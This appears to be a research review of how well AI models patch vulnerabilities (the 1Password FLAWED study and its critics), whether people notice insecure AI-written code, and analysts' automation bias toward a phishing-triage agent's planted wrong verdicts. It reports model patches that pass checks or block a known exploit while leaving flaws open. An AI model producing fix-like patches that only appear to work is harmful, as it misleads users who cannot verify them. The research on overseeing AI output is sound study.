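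The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws. In a 2025 test on the same flaws, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly repaired 33. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, the correct share rose from about 62% to about 80%. Together these figures imply that the number of wrong patches that passed fell from roughly 20 to roughly 11. Each combination was run only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall improvement is large. Meta (2025), in an article introducing its own patching benchmark, notes that Google's pioneering system fixed 15% of the crashes in Google's dataset.

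Even so, 20–40% of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests were wrong, depending on the combination. Team Atlanta examined 145 wrong patches and found that 55 changed what the program did, 38 treated the symptom instead of the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Another 15 relied on the wrong function or type of data. In one case, many agents measured a network packet by the length stated in the packet itself, which the sender can falsify.

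Another 15 patches used the wrong kind of defence. One flaw involved Log4j2, a widely used logging program that could look up information on other computers. The correct fix was to turn the lookups off, but many agents allowed them for a list of approved protocols. An approved list probably looks more careful to someone without a security background.

### The 1Password study

The lowest success rates come from 1Password, a company that sells a password manager. In August 2026 its new research team published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". The team chose six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March 26 and May 12, 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. One was "Copy Fail", which lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine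 gain powers they shouldn't have. The others were in Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The team deliberately chose difficult repairs, where the official fix had to change several files, functions or paths through the code.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5. They wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, some with correct information and some with incorrect, and combined each prompt with three ways of working. The model either had a single attempt, could revise its patch after automatic feedback, or could explore freely. They ran every combination 20 times with each model, which produced 6,480 patches. They discarded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

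The remaining 6,080 patches turned out as follows, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed the hole without other harm | 26.0% |
| Closed the hole but wrongly changed what the program did | 20.1% |
| Left the hole open, created a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the patches in the last row failed to fix the vulnerability. Only 4.5% of all the patches created a new one. The results varied widely among the six vulnerabilities.

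More than a third of the patches that closed the hole were fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed text from users to a component that could execute it as code. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one, but both models often just made certain characters in the text harmless, so a different attack string might still get through. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the research team's own page, reports that 17% of patches fix the flaw robustly.

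Prompts with better information produced more clean patches, which are those in the first row of the table. With carefully checked information and advice, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the prompt contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), a Japanese summary of the revised paper, gives the clean rate as 24.7% when the prompt suggested no repair and 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one. Models sometimes followed the wrong suggestion even after their own tools had returned information that contradicted it.

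So an operator who guesses at the cause may well do more harm than one who only describes the problem. Operators without expertise are also the most likely to pass on a bad diagnosis, perhaps from another chatbot, without realizing it is bad.

### Objections to the study

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a review that called the study misleading. Wheeler summarizes the main complaints in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the models ran on their default reasoning settings when higher ones were available. Trail of Bits calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. That count excludes cases in which the agent appeared to have used the official fix.

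The complaint about misleading prompts is a fair criticism of the 26.0% average, which depends on how many good and bad prompts the researchers wrote and so doesn't estimate what any real group of users would get. But misleading prompts can't explain most of the failures, because the clean rate was only 31% when the information was right.

Banning tests is a more serious handicap. A programmer who couldn't run the program would do worse too, and the 20-point gain in the Northwestern study suggests that testing can matter a lot. The default settings matter less here, because a small organization is likely to leave them alone. Both complaints matter more to someone who wants to know the most these models can do.

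The 86% figure doesn't refute the study. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls the figure far too generous as a measure of successful repair. In 1Password's results, 46.1% of patches closed the hole completely, with or without side effects. PatchBench has a very similar gap, with 83.1% of patches stopping the original crash and 45.3% solving the task. The resemblance is partly luck, since the tasks and definitions differ and the 86% covers only about half of 1Password's patches. Still, it isn't odd for most patches in a set to stop the known attack while fewer than half are correct.

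Another objection is that the study doesn't compare the 26.0% with how well people would have done, as flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile blog post, points out. The paper does describe human fixes for two pieces of software, and both of the first attempts were faulty. Linux's maintainers introduced a new error while fixing Copy Fail and had to correct it in their next change. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server, shipped a fix that let a visitor crash the server.

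Two cases are too few to estimate a human success rate, but they give reason to doubt that the rate is close to 100%. The right comparison also depends on the organization. A volunteer project would want to compare the agent with its own maintainer, while a firm with no programmer has to compare the agent's patch with leaving the vulnerability open until help arrives.

The Linux error also affected the results, because the researchers used the maintainers' faulty first fix as the answer key. Of the 783 model patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error. The team had the two models grade the patches, and their grades agreed with human reviewers only about two-thirds of the time. The models caught the error in 24 of the 248 patches. If the other 224 counted as new vulnerabilities, the overall rate would rise from 4.5% to about 8%.

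flyingpenguin reports a similar problem with Chrome. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach had only moved the flaw to another part of the code, and many of them received a clean grade. Both of these known grading errors flatter the models, whereas the misleading prompts and the ban on testing count against them. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes the FLAWED paper's scholarship. The FLAWED paper says there is very little prior work, although Meta had published its benchmark more than a year earlier. The paper's "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. These problems are a reason to trust the paper less where its claims are hard to check, but they don't change the counts, and 1Password has released all 6,480 patches for others to examine.

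Most of the people in this argument have a stake in it. 1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch its research team. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership with OpenAI in which Trail of Bits engineers use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. They proposed 64 code changes in the first week. A case study in the 1Password paper criticizes two of the project's patches. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, says the company was also the most recent former employer of all three of the paper's authors.

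### The October revision

1Password updated the study on October 26, 2026. The new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", a restriction that much of the press coverage had left out. The main percentages stayed the same. In its post, the company now acknowledges that the constraints it chose may have limited what the agents could produce, and leaves open whether stronger verification would have improved the results.

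The hypothesis also changed. In the August paper, the researchers expected the models to fail or create new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. In the current post, they expected a success rate above 67%. The same results confirm the first prediction and refute the second. The change doesn't affect the data, but it is a reason to ignore any suggestion that the outcome was a surprise.

1Password says 31% of patches were clean when the prompt contained correct information, but flyingpenguin, working from the August paper, gives a "fix rate" of 65.0% with correct guidance. The 65.0% most likely counts every patch that fixed the vulnerability, including those that changed the program's behavior. Across the whole study, that looser count is 46.1% and the strict one is 26.0%, so it makes sense that flyingpenguin's figure is higher.

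But the looser count should then also be higher for wrong guidance, and the two accounts report nearly the same figures there, 15.2% and 15%. One of them has probably mixed two measures or two groups of prompts. The 31% is the safer figure to use because 1Password explains what it counts. Wrong guidance lowers the figure substantially in both accounts, by 16 percentage points in one and 50 in the other.

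The advice that came out of the dispute is hard for an inexperienced operator to follow. Anthropic told 1Password that reading the code isn't enough to verify a patch, and that people should also run the software and try possible attacks on it. It said experts should still make the final decision. The August paper argued that anyone who understands a difficult flaw well enough to judge a patch for it could often have written the patch.

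## Whether people notice insecure code that a model wrote for them

Someone who asks for a patch knows the software has a flaw and can at least rerun the proof of concept. When a model writes new code, such as a login page, the user has no known flaw to test for, so the page seems finished if people can log in.

Experiments on this question measure three things that are easy to confuse: how insecure the finished code is, how secure its author thinks it is, and whether the author can find the flaw when told to look. A reminder to check the code could help a developer who hadn't thought about security, but not one who would search for the flaw and still miss it. The participants could program, so the results are only indirect evidence about someone like the dental clinic's office manager.

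### Less secure code and more confidence

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five small programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. A random 33 could query an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later coding agent of the same name), and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

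Each task had a trap. In one, participants had to write a function that opens only files in a folder called "/safedir". The assistant's code typically checked only that the file's address began with "/safedir". The address "/safedir/../payroll" passes that check but leads out of the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level".

The share of fully secure solutions was lower with the assistant on four of the five tasks:

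| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message cryptographically | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

Yet on every task, the people with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than the people without it did. One participant asked for code to sign a message and got code that worked except for a missing line. They added the line, wrote tests that confirmed the signing worked, and submitted an insecure solution. The error was subtle for this participant because none of the tests they thought to write checked security.

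The study's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person shifts its results by about seven percentage points. When the researchers pooled the tasks and allowed for people's backgrounds, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, against 0.05). The paper also reports that 7% of the unassisted group wrote database code that an attacker could hijack, but its table implies 21%, and only 21% is consistent with the other figures.

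The confidence finding has a similar problem. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. But the paper classifies only two of the unassisted solutions to that task as insecure, so the 2.0 may be the average of just two people's ratings. Still, among people with insecure code, those with the assistant gave higher average ratings on all five tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation.

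### A study that found little difference

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 programmers, nearly all of them students, write a shopping-list program in C, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On average, the assisted group produced severe security flaws at a lower rate per line of code, and the researchers concluded that any increase in that rate with an assistant was at most 10%.

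The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. Sandoval and colleagues' participants had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests, while Perry and colleagues allowed two hours for everything. The shopping list task required careful memory handling but not choosing an encryption method. The assistant was also a weaker version of Codex that suggested short continuations as people typed, so they wrote about 60% of the code themselves. In Perry and colleagues' study, people could ask for a whole solution and paste it in. That study's one task in C also gave mixed results, so the language may partly explain the difference.

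The result also depends slightly on the measure. The assisted group wrote longer programs, which lowers its rate of flaws per line. It had 2.21 severe flaws per function (a self-contained piece of the program) and the other group had 2.09, a difference of about 6% in the other direction. The effect is small on both measures. The paper's claim that such assistants introduce no new security risks is too strong, but the results make a large increase unlikely for this kind of task.

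People introduced 63% of the flaws in the assisted group's code, roughly in line with the share of the code they wrote. The assistant could also add copies of a mistake by suggesting it repeatedly. Of the 24 people who ended up with one common memory error, 17 first saw it in a suggestion. One of them received 69 suggestions containing the error, accepted five and kept four copies in the final program.

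Sandoval and colleagues used their exit questionnaire to collect demographic information, not opinions about the code. So their study can't confirm or contradict the finding that AI assistance makes people overconfident.

### Forty-four professional developers

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured both security and confidence. They hired 44 freelance developers to write two Java programs each, one with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without AI. The developers knew that the researchers would judge the programs on both function and security.

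Both programs relied on security interfaces, which are ready-made components for sensitive jobs. One had to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other had to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account and then count the unread messages.

Copilot greatly helped developers get the Gmail program, the harder of the two, to work. With it, 20 of 22 developers succeeded, in 23 minutes on average. Without it, 10 of 22 succeeded, in 62 minutes. Everybody completed the connection program.

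But none of the working programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. All 44 connection programs, for instance, left out the check that the name on a server's certificate matches the intended server. An attacker with a valid certificate for another address could impersonate that server. The program connects normally in ordinary tests, so the developer sees nothing wrong.

Every solution failed, so the overall result can't show whether Copilot helped or hurt. Developers made similar mistakes with and without it. In the connection task, 19 of 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version.

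After each task, the developers rated how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 11 of the 88 ratings, three with Copilot and eight without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The percentages in the paper also imply that they claimed a secure solution in 31 of 44 ratings each with and without Copilot. So these developers were badly overconfident, but Copilot doesn't seem to have caused it. However, some of the ratings were for Gmail programs that didn't work, which gave the developers an obvious reason for doubt.

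### How often models write insecure code

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that in BaxBench, a test in which models write the server side of web applications, roughly half of the working programs were open to attack. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling's finding that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools and found a detectable weakness in only 12.1% of them, though the rate was higher for Python files.

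These figures are compatible because a test's designers usually pick tasks in which a security mistake is possible, while many files in a real project do nothing sensitive. Automatic scanners also miss flaws, so 12.1% is probably too low even for ordinary files. An operator who asks for a script to rename photographs should expect a much lower error rate than one who asks for a customer login.

People write insecure code too, but *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), which compares more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java, finds more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-written ones, although that code was generally simpler. The AI-written samples came from versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder that are now old. All the figures here predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well write insecure code less often.

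### Scripts for people who do not program

For a small organization, the most relevant code is probably a short script that saves somebody an hour a week. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each write one script to collect prices from web pages, one to send emails to a list, and one to sort files into folders. They report that all nine scripts worked but contained exploitable vulnerabilities.

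The study doesn't provide enough support for the second claim. Kahn and Hastings had Claude Code review the scripts and list at most five vulnerabilities in each. It listed 45, the most allowed. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand or tried to exploit them. Merging duplicates left 17 kinds of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three chatbots.

One of the flaws rated most serious, with a severity score of 9.3, was that the price-collecting script will visit any address, including those inside the company's own network. That would be a grave flaw in a public website, where a stranger could type the address. Here, the office worker who runs the script types the address and could open the same page in a browser. A malicious website might still use a false "next page" link to send the script to an internal address, but the score looks too high for this use.

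Kahn and Hastings also put the chance that such users would identify a vulnerability at "effectively zero". They inferred this from other people's studies, including one in which beginning programming students understood model-written code only 32% of the time, and did not test it. No office workers took part, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, naming software libraries that few office workers would know. Someone who can't read code quite plausibly won't find a flaw by reading it, but the study did not measure how often such a person becomes suspicious for another reason or asks somebody to check.

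### What reviewers miss without AI

Developers also overlook flaws in code that people wrote. Two online experiments that predate current AI assistants measured how often this happens. Participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a short piece of Java code in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review code for managing employees' holidays. One version contained an SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which text that a user types becomes part of a command to the database. The other accepted negative numbers, which an employee could exploit. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code had a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

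In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed code for registering users. The code wrote passwords into an error log and scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be too weak. One group did an ordinary review, while another was told from the start that the researchers were interested in security.

| Planted flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found when told to look |
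|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative numbers accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 used for passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The figures on the right for the first two flaws include people who had already found them in the ordinary review.

About a fifth of reviewers noticed the insecure use of MD5 without prompting. Roughly another two-fifths could recognize it but apparently needed a reminder to think about security. The remaining two-fifths missed it even with the reminder, and several of them said they lacked the knowledge. Inattention and ignorance are therefore both common, and a reminder fixes only inattention. Adding a security checklist to the reminder made no significant difference, even when the researchers limited it to items relevant to that code.

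When the reviewers looked at the holiday code a second time, they knew for certain that it contained a vulnerability, which is a stronger hint than anyone gets in practice. Even so, 60 of the 146 never found it. Eight people explained that they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability, and many of the reports to curl result from the same mistake.

Years of experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment. In the first, people did better if they reviewed code often or said they thought about vulnerabilities while programming. A small firm that asks its most senior programmer to check a model's code may be choosing the wrong person. Two security engineers who tried out the 2022 task found both flaws, which suggests that specialist knowledge helps, but two people are too few to be sure.

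These rates don't transfer directly to code from a model. The participants knew they were reviewing code, and it was only about 140 to 160 lines long. A developer who receives a thousand lines of working code may not read them at all. On the other hand, the volunteers earned only a $5 donation to charity, and people may be more careful with their own product. The rates also leave out false alarms.

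No experiment has given people model-written code, asked how secure they think it is, and then told them to find the flaw. We therefore don't know how much of the overconfidence that Perry and Mousavi found would remain if people were simply told to look again.

### When somebody asks about security

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that none of the 14 mentioned security in a first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in the interview. Only two caught a security problem that the task description hadn't mentioned.

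One participant read the code and noticed that it took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. Another asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included an attack he hadn't thought of. The second method needs much less skill. The sample is tiny, though, and one participant who was satisfied with his result said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

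Mousavi and colleagues likewise found that only two of their 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers then reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated encryption protocol, but added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases. For the Gmail program, it recommended storing secrets more safely but did not mention three other weaknesses. A developer who had sent that request would have seen sensible improvements and no sign that anything was missing.

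A model can also recognize flaws in code it wrote. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of model-written code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable and asked each model to review its own work. The models called 70 of them (79%) vulnerable. The test included no secure code, so it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly call secure code vulnerable.

Mentioning security at the start seems to work better. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), 80 freelance developers wrote the part of a website that stores passwords. Some were told to store them securely, some to use an AI tool, some both and some neither. The security instruction significantly improved the results, and being told to use AI did not weaken that effect. Developers who used AI with security in mind scored higher than those who didn't use it. This is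 good evidence that the harm Perry and colleagues reported isn't inevitable, at least for a familiar problem with a well-known solution. But people have to know that passwords need special storage before they can ask for it.

Developers don't always follow security advice, even when they receive it. One of the two security-minded developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail program, received several recommendations and ended the task without acting on them. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested whether developers follow such advice. They recruited 76 freelancers, most of whom worked with an assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5 for storing passwords. Of the developers who received a notice about insecure AI recommendations, 32% still accepted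 a weak suggestion, believing it was secure and often saying they were confident. One likely explanation is that they believed the warning in general but couldn't tell that it applied to the code on their screen.

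## Whether security analysts catch a wrong verdict

In the best experiment on security analysts so far, they missed far more attacks when a machine had called those attacks harmless. This happened even though analysts should be among the people most likely to notice a wrong answer. Unlike most of the developers in the coding experiments, who weren't thinking about security when they accepted the model's code, analysts think about it all day. A model's verdict also often gives them a narrow question to check, such as whether a particular email is an attack.

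### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as commission and omission. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by deleting a genuine invoice because the software called it a scam. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the software didn't flag, for example by never looking at an intruder's login because no alert appeared. A wrong "harmless" verdict has elements of both, because the analyst follows bad advice and so lets an attack through without an alarm.

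If a tool is right 95% of the time and its user 70% of the time, the user should usually defer to the tool, so relying on a machine isn't a bias in itself. Refusing a machine's good advice is a serious mistake too, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

More accurate tools may make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

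People who work in security operations centres also worry about this. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them at 17 organizations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance ranked highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through. One manager expected staff to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip another, until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check the output. These are opinions, and the interviewers had put over-reliance on the list.

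There is some evidence that people's early experience with a tool affects how much they trust it later. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that, in a simulated operations centre, participants who saw early errors stayed sceptical even after the tool improved, while others gradually came to accept nearly everything. But the paper doesn't give the number of participants. It also reports that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it's unclear how only some of them could have seen the early errors.

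### Microsoft's trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), by James Bono of Microsoft, reports a much stronger experiment. It is a randomized trial of a Microsoft product, an agent that reads emails employees have reported as suspicious and decides whether they are malicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside the company each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. They could look at screenshots, the full text, the links and cleaned copies of any attachments.

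Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups. One group of 52 worked without the agent and got the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation, and got the emails it had flagged as malicious before the others. The other 59 got the emails in that same order but saw no verdicts and didn't know an AI had chosen the order.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. Each set of 25 contained one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The other 23 emails, four malicious and 19 harmless, had correct verdicts. To make a false "harmless" verdict convincing, Bono attached an explanation that suited the message. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft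 365 email.

| The email | The agent's verdict | Judged wrongly without the agent | Judged wrongly by analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |

The 46% in the first row is about 26 of 56 analysts, and the 17% is about 9 of 52. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001).

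When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw its verdicts were wrong about as often as those who didn't. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept malicious verdicts without checking them, and points out that those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one such error, so the real effect could be anywhere from about 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. Even in the group without the agent, nearly half the analysts got these emails wrong.

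The planted errors differ from real ones because the agent had correctly identified every one of these emails as malicious before Bono changed its verdict. Real errors involve malicious emails that the agent misclassified, and people may well misjudge such emails more often too, whether or not they see a wrong verdict.

The order of the emails could also explain part of the result. Analysts who saw the verdicts reached the malicious email deliberately labeled "harmless" somewhere among the last 20, after a run of mostly malicious emails, and may have relaxed by then. Comparing them with the group that saw the same order without verdicts could settle this, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed the mislabeled email.

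### Less willing to object

Analysts may have missed more malicious emails because they became worse at telling them from harmless ones, perhaps because they looked less carefully. Or they may have noticed the same warning signs as before and decided not to object. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two explanations.

Suppose every email gives the analyst some level of suspicion. For harmless emails, the levels follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For malicious emails, the curve has the same width but a higher average, and that average is the analyst's sensitivity. The analyst raises an alarm whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

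Let *H* be the share of malicious emails that analysts flag, *F* the share of harmless emails that they flag, and z(*p*) the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. Then:

threshold = −z(F)

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Without the agent, analysts flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had called harmless. On a standard bell curve, 35% lies above 0.39, so that was their threshold. They also flagged 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly called harmless. For 83% of the curve for these malicious emails to lie above the threshold, the curve's average has to be 0.95 above it, at 1.34.

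| Emails the agent called harmless | Without the agent | With the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails flagged (*H*) | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless emails flagged (*F*) | 35% | 14% |
| Threshold | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| Sensitivity | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Sensitivity fell slightly, while the threshold rose by about 0.7 standard deviations. If only the threshold had changed, analysts would have missed about 40% of the malicious emails, so the higher threshold accounts for roughly 23 points of the 29-point rise in the miss rate. Most of the extra misses seem to have occurred because analysts became less willing to object rather than less able to see a problem.

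This rough calculation uses pooled figures, treats each group as one analyst judging interchangeable emails, and assumes two bell curves of equal width. The small fall in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since it would disappear if four more of the 56 analysts had caught their planted email. The change in threshold is more reliable because it is based on 19 harmless emails per analyst.

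The same calculation for emails that the agent called malicious gives a sensitivity of 0.97 without the agent and 1.08 with it, and a threshold of 0.05 without it and −0.10 with it. A "harmless" verdict therefore moved the threshold several times as far as a "malicious" one. One plausible reason is that the analysts were already suspicious. Without any help they flagged a third of ordinary harmless emails, so a "malicious" verdict mostly matched what they were inclined to think, whereas a "harmless" verdict gave them a reason to be less suspicious.

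They also had good reason to take the agent's verdicts seriously. Bono had told them that about 95% of its "harmless" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were correct, which was exactly true of the emails they reviewed. Their pay depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one. The table below gives average results calculated from the same pooled figures.

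| | Correct out of 25 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | about 17 | about 29 |
| Analysts who saw the verdicts | about 21 | about 33 |
| Copying every verdict | 23 | 35 |

An analyst who copied the agent every time would have beaten both groups and finished much sooner. So by the trial's rules, the analysts who saw the verdicts deferred too little. Whether 46% is a sign of bias depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to raise a false alarm. A ratio of four to one seems low for an email that could let someone into the company's network.

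### Whether to stop checking harmless verdicts

Microsoft's product already closes the reports it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this arrangement because analysts tend to agree with a "harmless" verdict anyway, which leaves little benefit in showing them those emails.

The analysts' agreement with the agent is a poor argument for skipping review of the emails it calls harmless, since they agreed partly because they had seen its verdict. Even so, 54% of them caught the planted error, and no errors would be caught if nobody looked at those emails. The table scales the trial's mix up to 1,000 reported emails. The agent calls 800 of these harmless and is wrong on 40 of those. The hours are based on Bono's average times per email. The paper labels these times as seconds, but they only add up as minutes.

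| Who checks the 800 "harmless" emails | Attacks found, out of 40 | False alarms | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 22 | 106 | about 25 |
| Analysts who work without the agent | 33 | 266 | about 32 |

Analysts who see the agent's verdict raise about five false alarms for every attack they catch in the pile it called harmless. That seems worthwhile if a false alarm means a deleted newsletter. Working time is a better argument for Bono's position, since each attack caught this way takes about an hour, while analysts confirm an attack about every four minutes in the pile the agent called malicious. A team short of time should start with the malicious pile and check the harmless pile last, or only in part, but the extra time doesn't make checking it useless.

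The effect on protection is also less clear than the paper suggests. With an agent as accurate as the one in the trial, and nobody checking the emails it marked harmless, analysts found 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent. After adjustment for experience, the gap shrinks to four points and isn't statistically significant. Bono interprets this as no loss of protection, but a trial of this size can't rule out a loss of about 15 points. Having analysts check the emails marked harmless while seeing the agent's verdicts would raise the 70% to about 81%.

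However, the agent greatly reduced wasted effort. Only 42% of the emails that analysts flagged without it were malicious, compared with 88% when they used it and skipped the emails it had marked harmless. They also found roughly three times as many attacks per minute of work, and about four-fifths of that gain came from skipping those emails.

Bono's headline figures are higher still, at 6.5 times as many attacks per minute and a 77% improvement in a combined accuracy score. They are based on the assumption that the agent never makes a mistake. It made none on the 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about one time in twelve. In Microsoft's own tests on large samples, the agent caught around 80%, so the lower figures are more realistic.

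If an organization does want people to check verdicts of "harmless", it could hide the verdict until they have decided. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Hiding the verdict also addresses the analysts' problem, since the arithmetic suggests that they could mostly see what was wrong but were less inclined to say so. It is much less useful to an operator who can't judge an email without help.

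### What people without expertise gain

All of Bono's participants were professionals, although 44 had less than a year's experience. In other experiments, people with no security background did better with a model than without one.

Two of these also come from Microsoft and test its own security assistant, Copilot. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) gave 149 novices and 147 security professionals the same simulated attacks to investigate. Copilot raised the novices' average score on multiple-choice questions by 35%, from 7.15 to 9.67 out of 15. The professionals improved by only 7%, from 9.07 to 9.74. A later trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), found that Copilot made people who manage an organization's accounts and devices about 35% more accurate and about 30% faster.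 Their job is quite close to that of many operators.

With Copilot, the novices scored almost the same as the professionals. That is good if Copilot is right, but it may mean that both groups were largely passing on Copilot's answers and would pass on its mistakes too. The trial can't show whether they would, because nobody planted any wrong answers.

The participants also wrote a summary of the attack, and those with Copilot could paste in the one it produced. A language model graded the summaries by checking them for 15 key facts. Novices with Copilot included 10.6 of these on average, compared with 5.9 for those without it. But Edelman and colleagues didn't ask the grader to look for unsupported claims, so an invented fact would not have lowered a summary's score. The novices with Copilot also misjudged how much time it had saved them. They estimated 38 minutes on average, but finished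 only about five minutes sooner than the novices without it, some of whom had given up early.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study of 58 people by the Australian research agency CSIRO, which wasn't testing its own product. In it, 34 people tried to pick out phishing emails and 24 tried to recognize intrusions in records of network traffic. Everyone judged some cases alone and others with a model. None of the participants was a professional analyst, but they weren't typical office staff either. In the phishing group, 22 of the 34 had PhDs, and everyone in the intrusion group was studying or researching cybersecurity.

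| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails found | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Phishing alarms that were right | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Intrusions found | 59% | 50% | 75% |
| Intrusion alarms that were right | 73% | 100% | 78% |

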